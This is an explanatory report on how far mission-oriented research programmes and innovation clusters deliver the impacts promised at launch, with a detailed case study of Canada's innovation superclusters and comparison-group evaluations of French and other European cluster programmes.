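# How well do mission-oriented research programmes' promised impacts match what they deliver?

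## What research programmes promise and how delivery is checked

A mission-oriented programme is public research or innovation spending organised around a stated goal, often with a deadline. Politicians still invoke the Apollo moon landings as a model, but governments now also use the format for cancer, carbon emissions and industrial competitiveness. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counted more than 260 missions launched worldwide by the end of 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which established the Horizon Europe research programme, defines a mission fairly strictly, as a portfolio of research activities intended to achieve, "within a set timeframe, a measurable goal" that individual projects could not reach. The OECD definition, which few if any programmes fully meet, adds a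 co-ordinated package of measures that can run from research through regulation to the market, so a national hydrogen strategy alone would not qualify.

An innovation cluster is a group of linked firms, universities and public bodies, usually in one region or industry, that a government funds to work together. Clusters of firms also form without government policy, so the effect of the funding is hard to isolate.

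Sponsors of missions and clusters usually publish a launch projection, the impact they forecast when they announce a programme or seek its funding. This gives ministries, firms and laboratories with separate budgets the common objective they need to plan around. According to the OECD's *Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies for Net Zero* (2024), the legitimacy that comes from an agreed objective can also help to justify large budget requests.

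The need for money also pushes forecasts up. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell described an "overadvocacy trap" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that getting a new programme past institutional inertia takes so much effort that its advocates make grossly exaggerated claims, and then even a good programme falls short of them. Administrators foresee this disappointment and resist evaluation. The trap is one source of optimism bias, a tendency for forecasts to err on the favourable side on average. If the errors were random, about as many programmes would beat their forecasts as miss them.

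Campbell wanted advocates to argue from the seriousness of the problem instead of the certainty of their answer, and to say openly that they might need a second attempt if the first failed. Critics replied that if a leader sounds tentative about a programme, people will carry it out half-heartedly. Campbell acknowledged this problem but did not resolve it. Some exaggeration may be necessary to get any programme started, so a programme that falls short of the projections made at its launch can still have been worth its cost.

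### A device, a healthier population or a payback

Some sponsors promise a technical goal, meaning a device, a method or a scientific result. The Human Brain Project, for example, promised to simulate a brain. Experts can often check whether a technical goal was met by examining what the programme produced, provided the sponsor said in advance what would count as success.

Other sponsors promise a measurable social outcome. The five EU missions, which run to 2030, are examples, though not all of their headline targets fit that description. According to EU-Büro's *EU Missions in Horizon Europe until 2030*, the cancer mission aims to improve the quality of life of more than 3 million people, and the cities mission to deliver 100 climate-neutral and smart cities. Both targets describe a change in people's lives or surroundings. The soil mission's target is 100 "living labs and lighthouses",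 which are facilities, so the mission could meet it without improving Europe's soils. The oceans mission promises to revitalise and clean the seas, but its headline objective includes no number.

The third kind of promise is an economic return in jobs, output or tax revenue. Canada's government, for example, forecast jobs and growth from its innovation superclusters. Economic returns are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether a programme caused them, because economies add jobs anyway and a job created by a programme looks like any other.

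A single promise can blur these categories. In November 2025 the United States launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with artificial intelligence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) set the aim of doubling "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The aim has a number and a deadline, but productivity could mean papers per researcher, patents per dollar, or how quickly laboratories solve important problems, and a programme might double one of these while another fell.

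### From money spent to effects caused

Evaluators sort results along a chain: inputs are what a programme spends, outputs are what it directly produces, outcomes are what changes for users, and impacts are what changes in society because of the programme.

*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July 2026, which is an input. The first-year cohort of 297 projects, which the Department of Energy announced that October in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), is a very early output, since the projects had only been selected. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) An outcome would be laboratories completing experiments sooner because of Genesis tools, and the doubling would be an impact. It is reasonable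 for a one-year-old programme to show only inputs and outputs, but it is a problem when a sponsor offers outputs as evidence that the impact is on its way.

Even when society does change, the programme may have caused little of the change. Suppose the firms in a hypothetical cluster employ 10,000 people when the funding starts and 11,000 three years later. The gross effect, meaning all the change associated with the programme, is 1,000 jobs. Evaluators cannot observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme, so they estimate it from matched firms that received no money but resemble the supported ones in size, industry and past growth. If the matched firms grew by 7 per cent, the supported firms would have added 700 jobs at that rate anyway. The other 300 jobs are the programme's additionality, the part of the observed result that would not have happened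 without it. If 100 of those 300 came at the expense of competitors, who lost business to the subsidised firms and cut the same number of staff, the net effect is 200 jobs after subtracting both the counterfactual growth and the losses elsewhere.

| Step | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Added by supported firms (gross effect) | 1,000 |
| Would have appeared anyway, judging by matched firms | −700 |
| Drawn from competitors | −100 |
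| Net effect | 200 |

A minister who announces that a programme created 1,000 jobs and a critic who finds 200 can both be reading the data correctly. If the programme cost $100 million, the cost per job is $100,000 by the minister's count and $500,000 by the critic's.

The delivery ratio is the delivered result divided by the promised one, using the same measure and time span. If the sponsor had promised 500 net jobs in three years and the programme delivered 200, the ratio would be 200 ÷ 500, or 0.4. Using the gross figure of 1,000 jobs instead would give 2.0, making the programme appear to have delivered twice what was promised when it delivered less than half. If a sponsor promises "500 jobs" in a launch document without specifying gross or net, there is no single correct ratio.

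A mission can reduce research elsewhere, as well as jobs. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that Darío Gil, the official who leads the Genesis Mission, was disputing reports that his office had diverted research funds to it. If any of the money did come from other research, an estimate of the mission's net effect would have to subtract what that research would have found.

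Missions add a layer of co-ordination, with its own costs, to grants and programmes that mostly existed already. The OECD therefore asks for "double additionality": a mission should achieve more than no intervention would, and also more than ordinary science and innovation policy would. In the invented cluster, if plain grants for the same money would have produced 150 of the 200 net jobs, the mission format added 50.

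### Four ways to check

An audit compares a programme's records with its rules and stated targets. Auditors can find that money was paid out late, that a reported job has no payroll entry, or that nobody recorded a baseline. Records seldom show what would have happened without the programme, so an audit can more easily discredit a claimed result than show that the programme caused it.

An economic model estimates a programme's impact from the amount spent. It often relies on a multiplier, the change in economic output divided by the spending said to cause it. With a multiplier of 1.5, $100 million of spending is estimated to add $150 million of output. Models can include effects that a survey of the funded firms would miss, such as orders placed with their suppliers' suppliers. But the modeller often has to assume the multiplier or borrow it from other settings. If a sponsor uses the same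 model for both the ex ante evaluation (before the programme starts) and the ex post evaluation (after it has run), close agreement between the two may show little more than that the money was spent as planned.

Evaluators can estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group of firms, regions or people outside the programme. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among supported firms with the change among similar unsupported ones. In the invented cluster, the difference is 10 per cent minus 7 per cent, or 300 jobs on a base of 10,000. The method's weak point is selection, because governments tend to pick strong applicants, which would have grown faster anyway. The OECD considers this problem so serious in innovation policy that it calls comparisons between beneficiaries and others "hardly meaningful".

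That claim is too broad, because Campbell had described two ways around the problem decades earlier. An agency with more eligible applicants than places can hold a lottery, or it can score the applicants and apply a strict cut-off. With a cut-off, evaluators can compare applicants just above the line with those just below, who should be nearly identical. Matching on past growth is weaker than either method but still removes part of the bias. However, a comparison group does not automatically account for displacement. If it includes the competitors that lost 100 jobs, their losses make the supported firms look better than they are.

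Measuring the target directly, by counting deaths, metering emissions or testing the device, can show whether the stated goal was met. It cannot show why because, as Campbell observed, so much else changes at the same time that observers often cannot tell whether a project had any effect.

Full evaluations of missions are rare. *Missions for Governance* (Demos Helsinki, 2022) cited a survey in which only one in four practitioners had a clearly defined target for their mission and one in ten had a clear plan for monitoring and evaluation. The 30 mission teams that the OECD consulted for *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* (2025) raised difficulty with monitoring and evaluation more often than any other weakness in delivery.

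Missions are hard to evaluate partly because they have no clear boundaries. Larrue, Tõnurist and Jonason (2024) argued in *Monitoring and evaluation of mission-oriented innovation policies* that a mission contains many interventions at several levels, that its boundaries shift over time, and that traditional evaluation is badly suited to this. They proposed tracking the process instead, by checking whether the partners agree on an agenda, align their budgets and adjust when something fails. This is sensible management for a programme three years into a fifteen-year goal. However, it tests whether the mission is working as its designers intended, not whether it is achieving its goal, so it cannot measure how much of the promised impact has been delivered.

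### What happens to a measure under pressure

People change what they do when they know how others will judge them. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed the consequences in central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it "for control purposes".

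Goodhart later recalled, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that this was a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997. In Goodhart's own version, an indicator that moved reliably with the goal may stop doing so once people use it to guide their decisions.

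Campbell arrived at a similar law from social policy, but argued that the damage reaches the work as well as the statistic. The more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is on people to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. Campbell limited the claim to the United States, at least at first. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, as Campbell admitted, but the anecdotes are good. In Texarkana, a school experiment paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator caught the contractors teaching the answers to items on the final test.

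Measurement gaming means improving a reported indicator without a matching improvement in the thing it stands for, and it can happen without cheating. Campbell also described an employment office that rated staff by how many people they placed in work. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Officials running the invented cluster would face the same temptation if their superiors judged them on gross jobs, because the safest firms to fund are those about to hire anyway. The gross effect would stay at 1,000 jobs, and every figure in the annual report would be accurate. But comparison with matched firms might now suggest that 900 of those jobs would have been created anyway, instead of 700. With 100 still drawn from competitors, the net effect would be zero.

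Campbell suggested outside watchdogs and several imperfect indicators instead of one as defences, though he noted that at least one earlier writer doubted that using several indicators would help.

### Three questions for every case

Three questions apply to any programme. What did its sponsors promise, and by when? What, if anything, was measured, and by whom? Do the promise and the measurement use the same quantity over the same period?

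The Genesis Mission shows how a programme can answer the first two and still fail the third. The Department of Energy promised to double the productivity of American science by about 2035. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order behind the programme, requires the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the mission, to report to the President every year on the computing platform's status, its users, partnerships with companies, and research results including publications and prototypes. The order doesn't contain the doubling target, and neither it nor the launch announcement gives a baseline for scientific productivity or a method for measuring it. The annual reports could therefore meet all of the order's requirements without providing the data needed to calculate a delivery ratio.

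## Canada's innovation superclusters

In May 2017 Canada's government launched the Innovation Superclusters Initiative to raise Canadian firms' comparatively low spending on research. Companies, universities and research institutes would form consortia, propose projects together and share the cost with the government. In February 2018 the department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), picked five consortia, one in each region. They covered digital technology in British Columbia, plant protein in the Prairies, advanced manufacturing in Ontario, artificial intelligence for supply chains in Quebec, and ocean industries in the Atlantic provinces.

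When it named the winning clusters, the Government of Canada (2018) said it expected the programme to create more than 50,000 "middle-class jobs" and add C$50 billion to the economy over ten years. The budget was C$950 million over five years, including C$918 million for the clusters themselves. Their partners had to match that C$918 million dollar for dollar. Navdeep Bains, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that 50,000 jobs was "a very minimum benchmark" (reproduced on openparliament.ca).

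### Where the 50,000 jobs came from

ISED does not appear to have published the method behind either number. Four years later, its own evaluation of the programme (ISED, 2022) traced the jobs target to economic modelling by the Conference Board of Canada, a research organisation, but did not give the model's assumptions or explain where the C$50 billion came from. The evaluation defined the target as covering direct jobs on the funded projects, indirect jobs at their suppliers, and induced jobs in the shops and restaurants where all these workers spend their wages. Jobs had to be "created/anticipated" by 31 March 2028, so on a strict reading a job that was only expected by then would count.

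The consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates, in *Superclusters, Cold Fusion and Perpetual Motion*, added up the GDP projections for each cluster and got C$53.5 billion, which it called "utterly risible". It then divided each cluster's promised GDP by its promised jobs. The digital cluster was expected to create 13,500 jobs, according to the government's own release, *Canada’s new Digital Technology Supercluster expected to create over 13,500 middle-class jobs* (2018). It would add about C$370,000 of output per job, while the ocean cluster would add C$4.67 million. Across the Canadian economy, GDP had recently grown by about C$250,000 for each new job. Industries differ in how much labour they use, but a twelvefold gap between two technology programmes suggests that nobody had put the five projections on a common basis.

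The bidders had claimed even more. According to the same consultancy, the protein consortium's bid promised 40,000 direct and 120,000 indirect jobs, when Saskatchewan's labour force was about 600,000. This fits Campbell's overadvocacy trap, since the consortia were competing for a fixed pot of money. ISED officials evidently recognised the exaggeration, as their figure for the cluster was 4,500 jobs, 97 per cent below the bid's total. However, the size of that discount doesn't make 4,500 a sound estimate.

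In another exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, Bains told members of parliament that "third party experts" had validated the expected jobs and economic activity. Without the model or the experts' calculations, outsiders could only judge whether the totals were plausible.

### The budget officer's check

The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who provides Canada's Parliament with economic and financial analysis, tried to test both forecasts in *The Innovation Superclusters Initiative* (2020). The GDP forecast was simpler to test. The federal government planned to give the clusters C$918 million, and companies, universities and other partners had announced C$1,087 million, for a total of C$2,005 million. For that spending to raise GDP by C$50 billion, the multiplier, or GDP added per dollar spent, would have to be about 25 (50 ÷ 2.005).

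The officer compared this with published estimates of the GDP gained per dollar of research spending. A European review gave a range of roughly 3 to 8. The highest single estimate, 8.82, was for American military research, used as a proxy for mission-oriented spending in general. Applying 8.82 to spending on the clusters gives C$17.7 billion, a little over a third of the promised amount. The officer rounded this to C$18 billion and called it optimistic.

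Even that estimate was generous, because the American study measured effects over several decades, while the clusters had ten years. The study's multiplier of 8.82 was also for government spending, but the officer applied it to the partners' money as well. Applied to the federal C$918 million alone, it gives about C$8.1 billion. On the other hand, the officer warned that many of the studies in the European review concerned medical research and might not apply to manufacturing or fisheries, and noted that individual clusters could do extremely well. But meeting the forecast would have required nearly three times the highest multiplier in the literature, and the officer concluded that the government was "highly unlikely" to meet it.

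The officer based the jobs estimate on the projects' own forecasts. By March 2020 the clusters had announced 45 projects, and 24 of these had reported how many jobs they expected to create. Their forecasts totalled 2,594 jobs on C$183 million of combined spending, or about 14 jobs per C$1 million. The officer applied this rate to the C$277 million that ISED and its partners had committed to all 45 projects, which gave 3,916 jobs. After C$71 million was set aside for administration, C$1,657 million remained to be spent, and the same rate gave another 23,424 jobs. The total, allowing for rounding, was 27,341.

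News coverage compared this estimate of 27,341 jobs with the promised 50,000 and reported that the programme would create just over half the jobs, a delivery ratio of 0.55. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the officer counted only direct jobs over five years, whereas the target, as ISED's evaluators later explained, included indirect and induced jobs over ten. If each direct job supported another 0.83 jobs elsewhere in the economy, 27,341 would become 50,000. The officer's estimate was also scaled up from the number of jobs that 24 project teams hoped to create when they started, rather than from jobs delivered, and the officer could not tell whether the jobs would be permanent or temporary, full-time or part-time.

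The officer had also asked how ISED would judge whether the clusters were speeding up innovation, the programme's main purpose. ISED listed some things it would monitor, such as productivity and new products, but gave no numerical targets. The Logic's *Innovation minister says under scrutiny superclusters are about the long term* reported that the department had set performance targets only in March 2020, two years after choosing the clusters.

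### "It was early"

The clusters' chief executives objected within a day, as Lowey reported in *Parliamentary Budget Officer’s pessimistic report on innovation superclusters used outdated data* (2020). The budget officer's data stopped on 6 March 2020, seven months before publication, and the office had not contacted the clusters for newer figures. The digital cluster's projects were worth C$223 million by July, compared with C$69 million in the officer's table. Partners also had to spend their own money first and claim it back later, so federal payments would always come after the work. Kendra MacDonald of the ocean cluster said that "it was early" to extrapolate, and Julien Billot of Scale AI, the Quebec cluster, said it made no sense to judge ten-year goals at this stage.

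They had a fair point about the pace of spending. By March 2020 ISED had spent C$30 million of a planned C$104 million, or 29 per cent, and more than half of that spending was on administration. Two years later, according to ISED's *Audit of the Innovation Supercluster Initiative* (2023), the government had advanced C$563.6 million to the clusters. This was 79 per cent of the C$717 million originally scheduled by then, though the clusters had not necessarily spent it all. Progress was uneven. Billot had described the clusters as "perfectly on time and on target", but Scale AI had drawn only 32 per cent of its federal money with one year of the original five remaining.

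However, the reply did not affect the GDP calculation. The officer had already assumed that the clusters and their partners would spend every dollar they had announced, so faster spending could not change the result or make a multiplier of 25 more plausible in October than it had been in March.

The complaint about extrapolating from a few early projects applied better to the jobs estimate, but newer data did not support the clusters' case there either. By August 2021, project teams had reported to ISED that they expected to create or maintain 11,546 direct jobs. By the end of September, the clusters had announced 256 projects averaging C$4.7 million each, or C$1.2 billion in all. That is a little under 10 jobs per C$1 million, compared with the 14 that the officer had used. The rate is rough, because the dates differ by a month and some projects may not have reported a jobs figure, but it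 gives no reason to think the officer's estimate was too low.

Meanwhile, a spokesperson for the minister's office gave a much better number, telling The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, that the clusters were on track to exceed 50,000 jobs and had already created more than 6,100 "net new jobs".

### What the department's own reviewers could confirm

ISED's evaluation branch examined the programme up to March 2021 and published its findings a year later. It could not validate any total for jobs created so far. The clusters often did not specify in their annual reports whether a job was direct, indirect or only expected, and the project reports gave only the number each team had anticipated at the outset. Seventeen months after the minister's office claimed 6,100 net new jobs, the department's evaluators had no reliable count of either gross or net jobs.

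The most concrete evidence came from a survey, in which 27 organisations reported 252 new jobs. Together they employed almost 50,000 people, so the programme had added about half of one per cent to their workforce. They also reported 46 new or improved products, with sales of C$14 million a year. The sample was small and taken early on, so it would be unfair to scale these figures up. Still, the evaluators headed this part of their report with the finding that the programme was "helping to spur job creation", which they based mainly on interviews and case studies. Many of the interviewees had received money from the programme or helped to run it, and the evaluators acknowledged that this might have biased the findings upwards.

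The evidence on private investment was better. Partners had put in about C$1.60 for every federal dollar on technology projects, well above the one-to-one minimum. But this ratio measures spending rather than results, and some of the partners' money would have gone into research anyway. Interviewees thought that large companies in Scale AI's projects, such as Air Canada and Boeing, might have invested in artificial intelligence without the cluster, while smaller firms would have had less interest and fewer resources. If that is right, the programme increased investment mostly among the small firms, and the ratio overstates its effect most where large companies contribute most.

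The audit, which ISED's auditors finished in September 2022, covered management controls, not economic results. The auditors were satisfied with how the programme approved and reconciled payments, but less satisfied with the project activity reports, in which clusters describe each project's cost, partners and expected benefits. Some of the 29 reports they sampled were incomplete or contained little about how the project served the programme's aims. The auditors warned that ISED might therefore be unable to vouch for some of its performance indicators. These flaws matter because the next and largest estimate of the programme's impact relied on the reports.

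### EY's estimate

ISED planned early on to have an outside firm measure progress towards the jobs target, and it hired the consultancy EY. The Logic's *Critics call for public superclusters review* reported in 2022 that EY's first analysis remained private. The second, *Global Innovation Clusters* (2024), is public and has become the main official account of the programme's achievements. Its headline figures are cumulative from 2018.

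| Period ending | Added GDP (C$ billion, 2024 prices) | Full-time-equivalent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3.3 | 34,958 |
| March 2029 (forecast) | 8.1 | 83,368 |
| March 2035 (forecast) | 13–16 | 128,760–153,060 |

EY used an input-output model, which converts spending into direct, indirect and induced output and jobs, based on a table of how much each industry buys from every other. EY entered four streams of money: federal funding, partners' spending, sales of products that came out of the projects, and follow-on investment that the projects attract later.

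The first two streams are the cost of the programme, and they account for about C$2.9 billion of the C$3.3 billion in GDP up to March 2024 and for 94 per cent of the jobs. Sales of new products, the model's closest measure of a return on the research, contributed about C$0.4 billion over six years. If the government and its partners had spent the same money on refurbishing offices, an input-output model would also have estimated billions in GDP and thousands of jobs.

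EY acknowledged in its appendix that the model assumes firms can expand without drawing workers away from other employers. A software engineer who leaves a bank to join a cluster project therefore counts as a new job, and the bank's vacancy is not subtracted. The model also leaves out what the money could have done elsewhere. The totals are therefore gross effects, and EY wrote that readers should not treat the results as "causal impacts". EY also relied on unaudited data that it did not verify, much of it from the project activity reports that ISED's auditors had found inadequate.

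EY's model also understates some benefits of research. It treats research like any other purchase, so it leaves out the gains when a discovery in one firm makes others more productive. Economists who estimate multipliers for research spending try to measure those gains. If the clusters have produced an important technology, EY's method would count the sales but not the wider gains.

EY's forecasts also rely on the assumption that industry will keep investing after the federal subsidy stops. EY counted no follow-on investment before 2024–25, and named three projects that had together attracted just over C$40 million. It expected follow-on investment to add C$0.18 billion to GDP in 2027–28 and C$0.52 billion in 2028–29, the first year without federal funding. The figure jumps partly because EY reclassified some of what had been partners' matching money as follow-on investment. By 2035, follow-on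 investment makes up about C$4.9 billion of the C$14 billion in EY's most likely scenario. Partners' past spending is weak evidence for the assumption, because they had to spend to get the federal money, but it may still prove right.

EY's totals also cover a bigger programme than the one Canada announced in 2018. The government added C$60 million in 2021 and C$750 million in 2022, which raised federal funding for the clusters from C$918 million to about C$1.73 billion. The totals include all the funding announced up to 2027–28, according to the notes to EY's forecasts, as well as some grants from two other federal programmes, for quantum technology and artificial intelligence.

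Even so, GDP gains are on course to fall far short of the C$50 billion forecast. EY's annual figures add up to about C$7.4 billion by March 2028, roughly when the ten years end, which is a delivery ratio of 0.15. If GDP scaled with federal funding, the original budget would have produced about C$3.9 billion, a ratio of 0.08. EY's most favourable scenario reaches C$16 billion in 2035, seven years late and still less than a third of the forecast. All these comparisons are with C$50 billion as a cumulative total. Higher Education Strategy Associates took it to mean that the economy would be C$50 billion a year larger by 2028, and EY's figure for that year is C$0.6 billion.

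### Counting the same jobs six ways

EY's total of 83,368 jobs exceeds the target of 50,000, but it counts job-years. EY published a figure for every year, and these annual figures add up exactly to its totals of 34,958, 83,368 and, in the most likely scenario for 2035, 136,531. Each year's figure follows that year's spending, so a job that lasts five years is counted five times. EY's appendix gives the unit as "FTE jobs and worker years", but the summary calls them jobs.

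Far fewer people are at work at any one time. EY put the number at 8,244 in 2023–24 and expected it to peak at 15,858 in 2025–26, when spending was due to be highest, then fall to 5,791 in 2027–28, the final year before the deadline.

| What is counted | Number | Divided by 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs that project teams expected, August 2021 (ISED) | 11,546 | 0.23 |
| Direct jobs over five years, scaled up from 24 projects (budget officer) | 27,341 | 0.55 |
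| Job-years up to March 2024 (EY) | 34,958 | 0.70 |
| Job-years up to March 2028, partly forecast (EY) | 76,262 | 1.53 |
| Jobs in the peak year, 2025–26, forecast (EY) | 15,858 | 0.32 |
| Jobs in the deadline year, 2027–28, forecast (EY) | 5,791 | 0.12 |

Only the last three rows could serve as a delivery ratio for the 2028 target, because the others stop early or leave out indirect and induced jobs. Between those three, the result runs from about an eighth of the promise to half as much again, and all of them come from the same model and the same data. (EY's own headline of 83,368 is higher than the 76,262 here because it includes a year after the deadline.)

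Which row is right depends on what counted as a job in the Conference Board's model, and ISED has not made that clear. Someone who hears a minister promise 50,000 middle-class jobs will probably picture 50,000 people in lasting posts, as Higher Education Strategy Associates did at the time. On that reading, the programme will fall far short. But input-output models usually produce job-years, and the original forecast was quite possibly in job-years too. The promise would then have meant an average of 5,000 people at work over ten years, much less than it sounded, and EY's 76,262 would be the proper comparison.

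The job count would still need correcting for the larger budget. Most of these job-years come directly from spending, so nearly doubling the federal money nearly doubles the count. Scaling 76,262 back in proportion to the original C$918 million gives about 40,500, or 0.81 of the target. This adjustment is crude, but it suggests that the programme exceeds its target because of the extra money. No version of the count subtracts jobs that would have existed anyway.

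### What a supercluster is

The promise was hard to check partly because the government never settled what a supercluster was. David Wolfe and Travis Southin, political scientists at the University of Toronto, interviewed 75 policymakers and others for a study in the journal *Canadian Public Administration*. They found no definition of "supercluster", Lowey (2026) reported in *Government failed to learn previous policy lessons in creating the innovation “superclusters” program*. Researchers use "cluster" for a geographical concentration of related firms that compete and co-operate. ISED's consortia had a home region but recruited nationally, and only 62 per cent of the manufacturing cluster's partners were in Ontario.

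The programme's aims also changed. One ISED official told Wolfe and Southin that the department had planned to support one to three consortia but chose five to avoid a political backlash from regions that would have been left out. In 2022 the government renamed the programme Global Innovation Clusters and gave it common missions that included fighting climate change and making supply chains more resilient, but not strengthening regional clusters. Wolfe and Southin complained that EY's analysis, too, used terms from different ideas of a cluster interchangeably.

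If the programme was regional policy, the natural test is whether the chosen regions outgrew similar ones. According to Lowey's *Federal government ignored successful cluster characteristics in creating innovation “superclusters” program* (2026), Wolfe and Southin argued that the only reasonable course is to treat the clusters as five industry-led research consortia, which is what they are in practice. They added that Canada's research performance has nonetheless kept declining. John Knubley, a former deputy minister who defended the programme, had proposed a similar standard in Research Money's *Superclusters doing good things for Canada’s innovation ecosystem despite criticisms*, saying that the clusters should be judged by how they "move the needle" on national innovation.

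That test reveals little because the clusters were too small to pass it. Canada spent 1.6 per cent of GDP on research in 2019, or more than C$30 billion. The clusters and their partners had invested C$3.39 billion in total by the end of 2025, or less than half a billion a year. Even if every dollar had been additional, national research spending would have risen by only 1 to 2 per cent, too little to reverse a decline or show up clearly in national statistics. Yet the government promoted a programme of this size with a forecast of C$50 billion.

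ISED now reports success against other targets, none of which covers jobs or GDP. Its *Global Innovation Clusters by the numbers* lists four, which it dates to the 2017 launch: at least four participants per project, at least one small or medium-sized firm per project, C$1.50 of partner money per federal dollar, and 830 members across the five clusters. The clusters have beaten all four. Membership passed 11,000 by December 2025, more than 13 times the target. But the clusters have few barriers to joining, and they already had about 1,300 members in 2018–19, their first year, according to the 2022 evaluation.

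The same page reports that 42.8 per cent of the small and medium-sized firms in cluster projects are high-growth firms by revenue, against 6.8 per cent nationally. EY found that the digital cluster's smaller partners increased their staff by 17 per cent in 2020–21, while their industry grew its staff by 3 per cent. But the clusters chose ambitious firms with money to invest in research, and these firms would probably have outgrown the average without help. ISED acknowledges that it cannot attribute the difference to the programme.

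A comparison with matched firms, as evaluators have done for cluster programmes in France, Britain and Belgium, would be more informative. ISED may already have much of the data it would need, because its agreements with Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, cover economic data on cluster members and project participants.

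## Cluster programmes in France, Britain and Belgium tested against comparison groups

EY's count of Canadian jobs included any that would have existed without the programme. For cluster programmes in France, London, Flanders and Wallonia, economists have used comparison groups to estimate what would have happened anyway. The aims they quote for these programmes include no forecast of jobs or GDP like Canada's, so a delivery ratio cannot be calculated. But the governments did promise to make firms more competitive, and most funded joint research to achieve this. The studies can therefore test whether programmes that increased research also increased sales, exports, jobs or productivity.

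### Difference-in-differences in small numbers

Suppose firms in a programme each employ 10 researchers when it starts and 14 three years later, while similar firms outside it go from 8 to 10. The supported firms gained 4 and the others gained 2, so the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 researchers per firm. Comparing the gains removes the effect of the supported firms' higher starting level and of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession.

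The estimate is right only if the supported firms would also have gained 2 researchers without the programme. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and they judge how plausible it is by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends before the programme began.

| Researchers per firm | Three years before | At launch | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported firms | 7 | 10 | 14 |
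| Other firms | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In this example, the gap had already grown by 1 in the three years before launch, so half of the apparent effect is probably the old trend continuing. Subtracting that earlier growth from the later growth, a correction known as triple differences, leaves an effect of 1.

Such trends are common because governments prefer strong applicants, though some programmes attract firms in trouble. Dujardin, Louis and Mayneris cite French evidence of both in the literature review of *Les Pôles de compétitivité wallons*. Exports by firms in the French competitiveness clusters were already growing faster than those of other firms before the clusters existed, while firms in an older French scheme were losing ground before they joined. A simple comparison would therefore make the clusters look more effective than they were and the older scheme less effective.

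To match firms on many characteristics at once, evaluators usually estimate each firm's probability of joining, then compare members with non-members that had about the same probability. This removes only the differences that appear in the data. If a firm joins because it is about to launch a promising product, the non-member it is matched with probably has no such product, and evaluators will attribute the sales to the programme.

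### More research in France, but few other gains

The French government launched its competitiveness clusters (*pôles de compétitivité*) in 2004 and chose the first in 2005. Each is an association of firms, laboratories and training institutions working on a common theme. Officials expected 25 to 30 bids, received 104 and accepted 66, according to the École de Paris du management, a French management forum. They had considered limiting the number of clusters but dropped the idea because they judged it technically and politically difficult. Canada's officials later ended up with more superclusters than they had planned, too.

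In a reply to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 24343*), the government described the policy as strengthening the competitiveness of the French economy, notably through research and innovation. Mar and Massard (2019), in *Animate the cluster or subsidize collaborative R&D?*, add that planners wanted firms to turn joint research into new products and become first in their markets. Neither aim had a numerical target. Some economists doubted the whole idea of clusters. Duranton, Martin and colleagues (2008), in *Les pôles de compétitivité*, warned that clusters could harm a region by tying it to the fate of one industry, especially in a country like France where workers seldom move.

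Private audit firms evaluated the clusters positively for the government in 2008, and the government then extended the programme. A report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, said that the clusters had proved themselves. But according to France Stratégie, the government's policy institute, nobody had yet shown that cluster firms used the public money to do more research.

Two of its economists, Haithem Ben Hassine and Claude Mathieu, looked for that evidence in data on individual firms from 2006 to 2012. They found it, as France Stratégie's *France's Business Clusters Found to Pay Off* (2017) reported. Each euro of subsidy was associated with three euros of research spending, nearly two of which came from the firm itself. Between 2005 and 2012, cluster firms hired 27.5 per cent more research staff than comparable firms. But cluster membership made no measurable difference to sales,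 patents, exports, total staff or value added in 2012.

The result for total staff counts less against the programme than it seems to. In Mar and Massard's sample of small and medium-sized firms, participants had about 6 researchers in a workforce of about 48. If the programme raised the number of researchers by 27.5 per cent, it added little more than one person per firm, or under 3 per cent of the staff, and ordinary hiring and firing could easily hide that. This explanation is less convincing for patents, which should rise roughly in proportion to research if the extra research is as productive as the existing research.

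Other economists have found gains where Ben Hassine and Mathieu did not. Chaudey and Dessertine (2018), in *Impact sur l'emploi de la participation aux projets de R&D*, found a positive effect on employment, but they studied only firms in research projects that the clusters had endorsed, not all cluster members. A project gives a firm work to hire for. Including many members without one, which may do no more than attend the cluster's events, pulls the average effect towards zero.

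Mar and Massard tested this explanation by separating the effects of cluster membership from those of subsidised projects. They divided small and medium-sized firms into four groups: members with a project, members without one, non-members with a project, and firms with neither. Research and employment rose substantially among participants, while effects on turnover, value added and exports were weak or absent. As expected, firms with both membership and a project gained most. Membership alone had a stronger effect than a project alone, even though networking and shared services received less than a tenth of the clusters' budget.

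If that is right, France could have got much of the benefit cheaply. But the comparison is lopsided, because Mar and Massard had 5,963 yearly observations of firms that were only members and 358 of firms that only had a project. They also suggested that earlier studies had underestimated the policy's effect by counting non-members with projects as unsupported. That is true in principle, but the error must have been small, because there were only 358 such observations against more than 27,000 of firms with no support.

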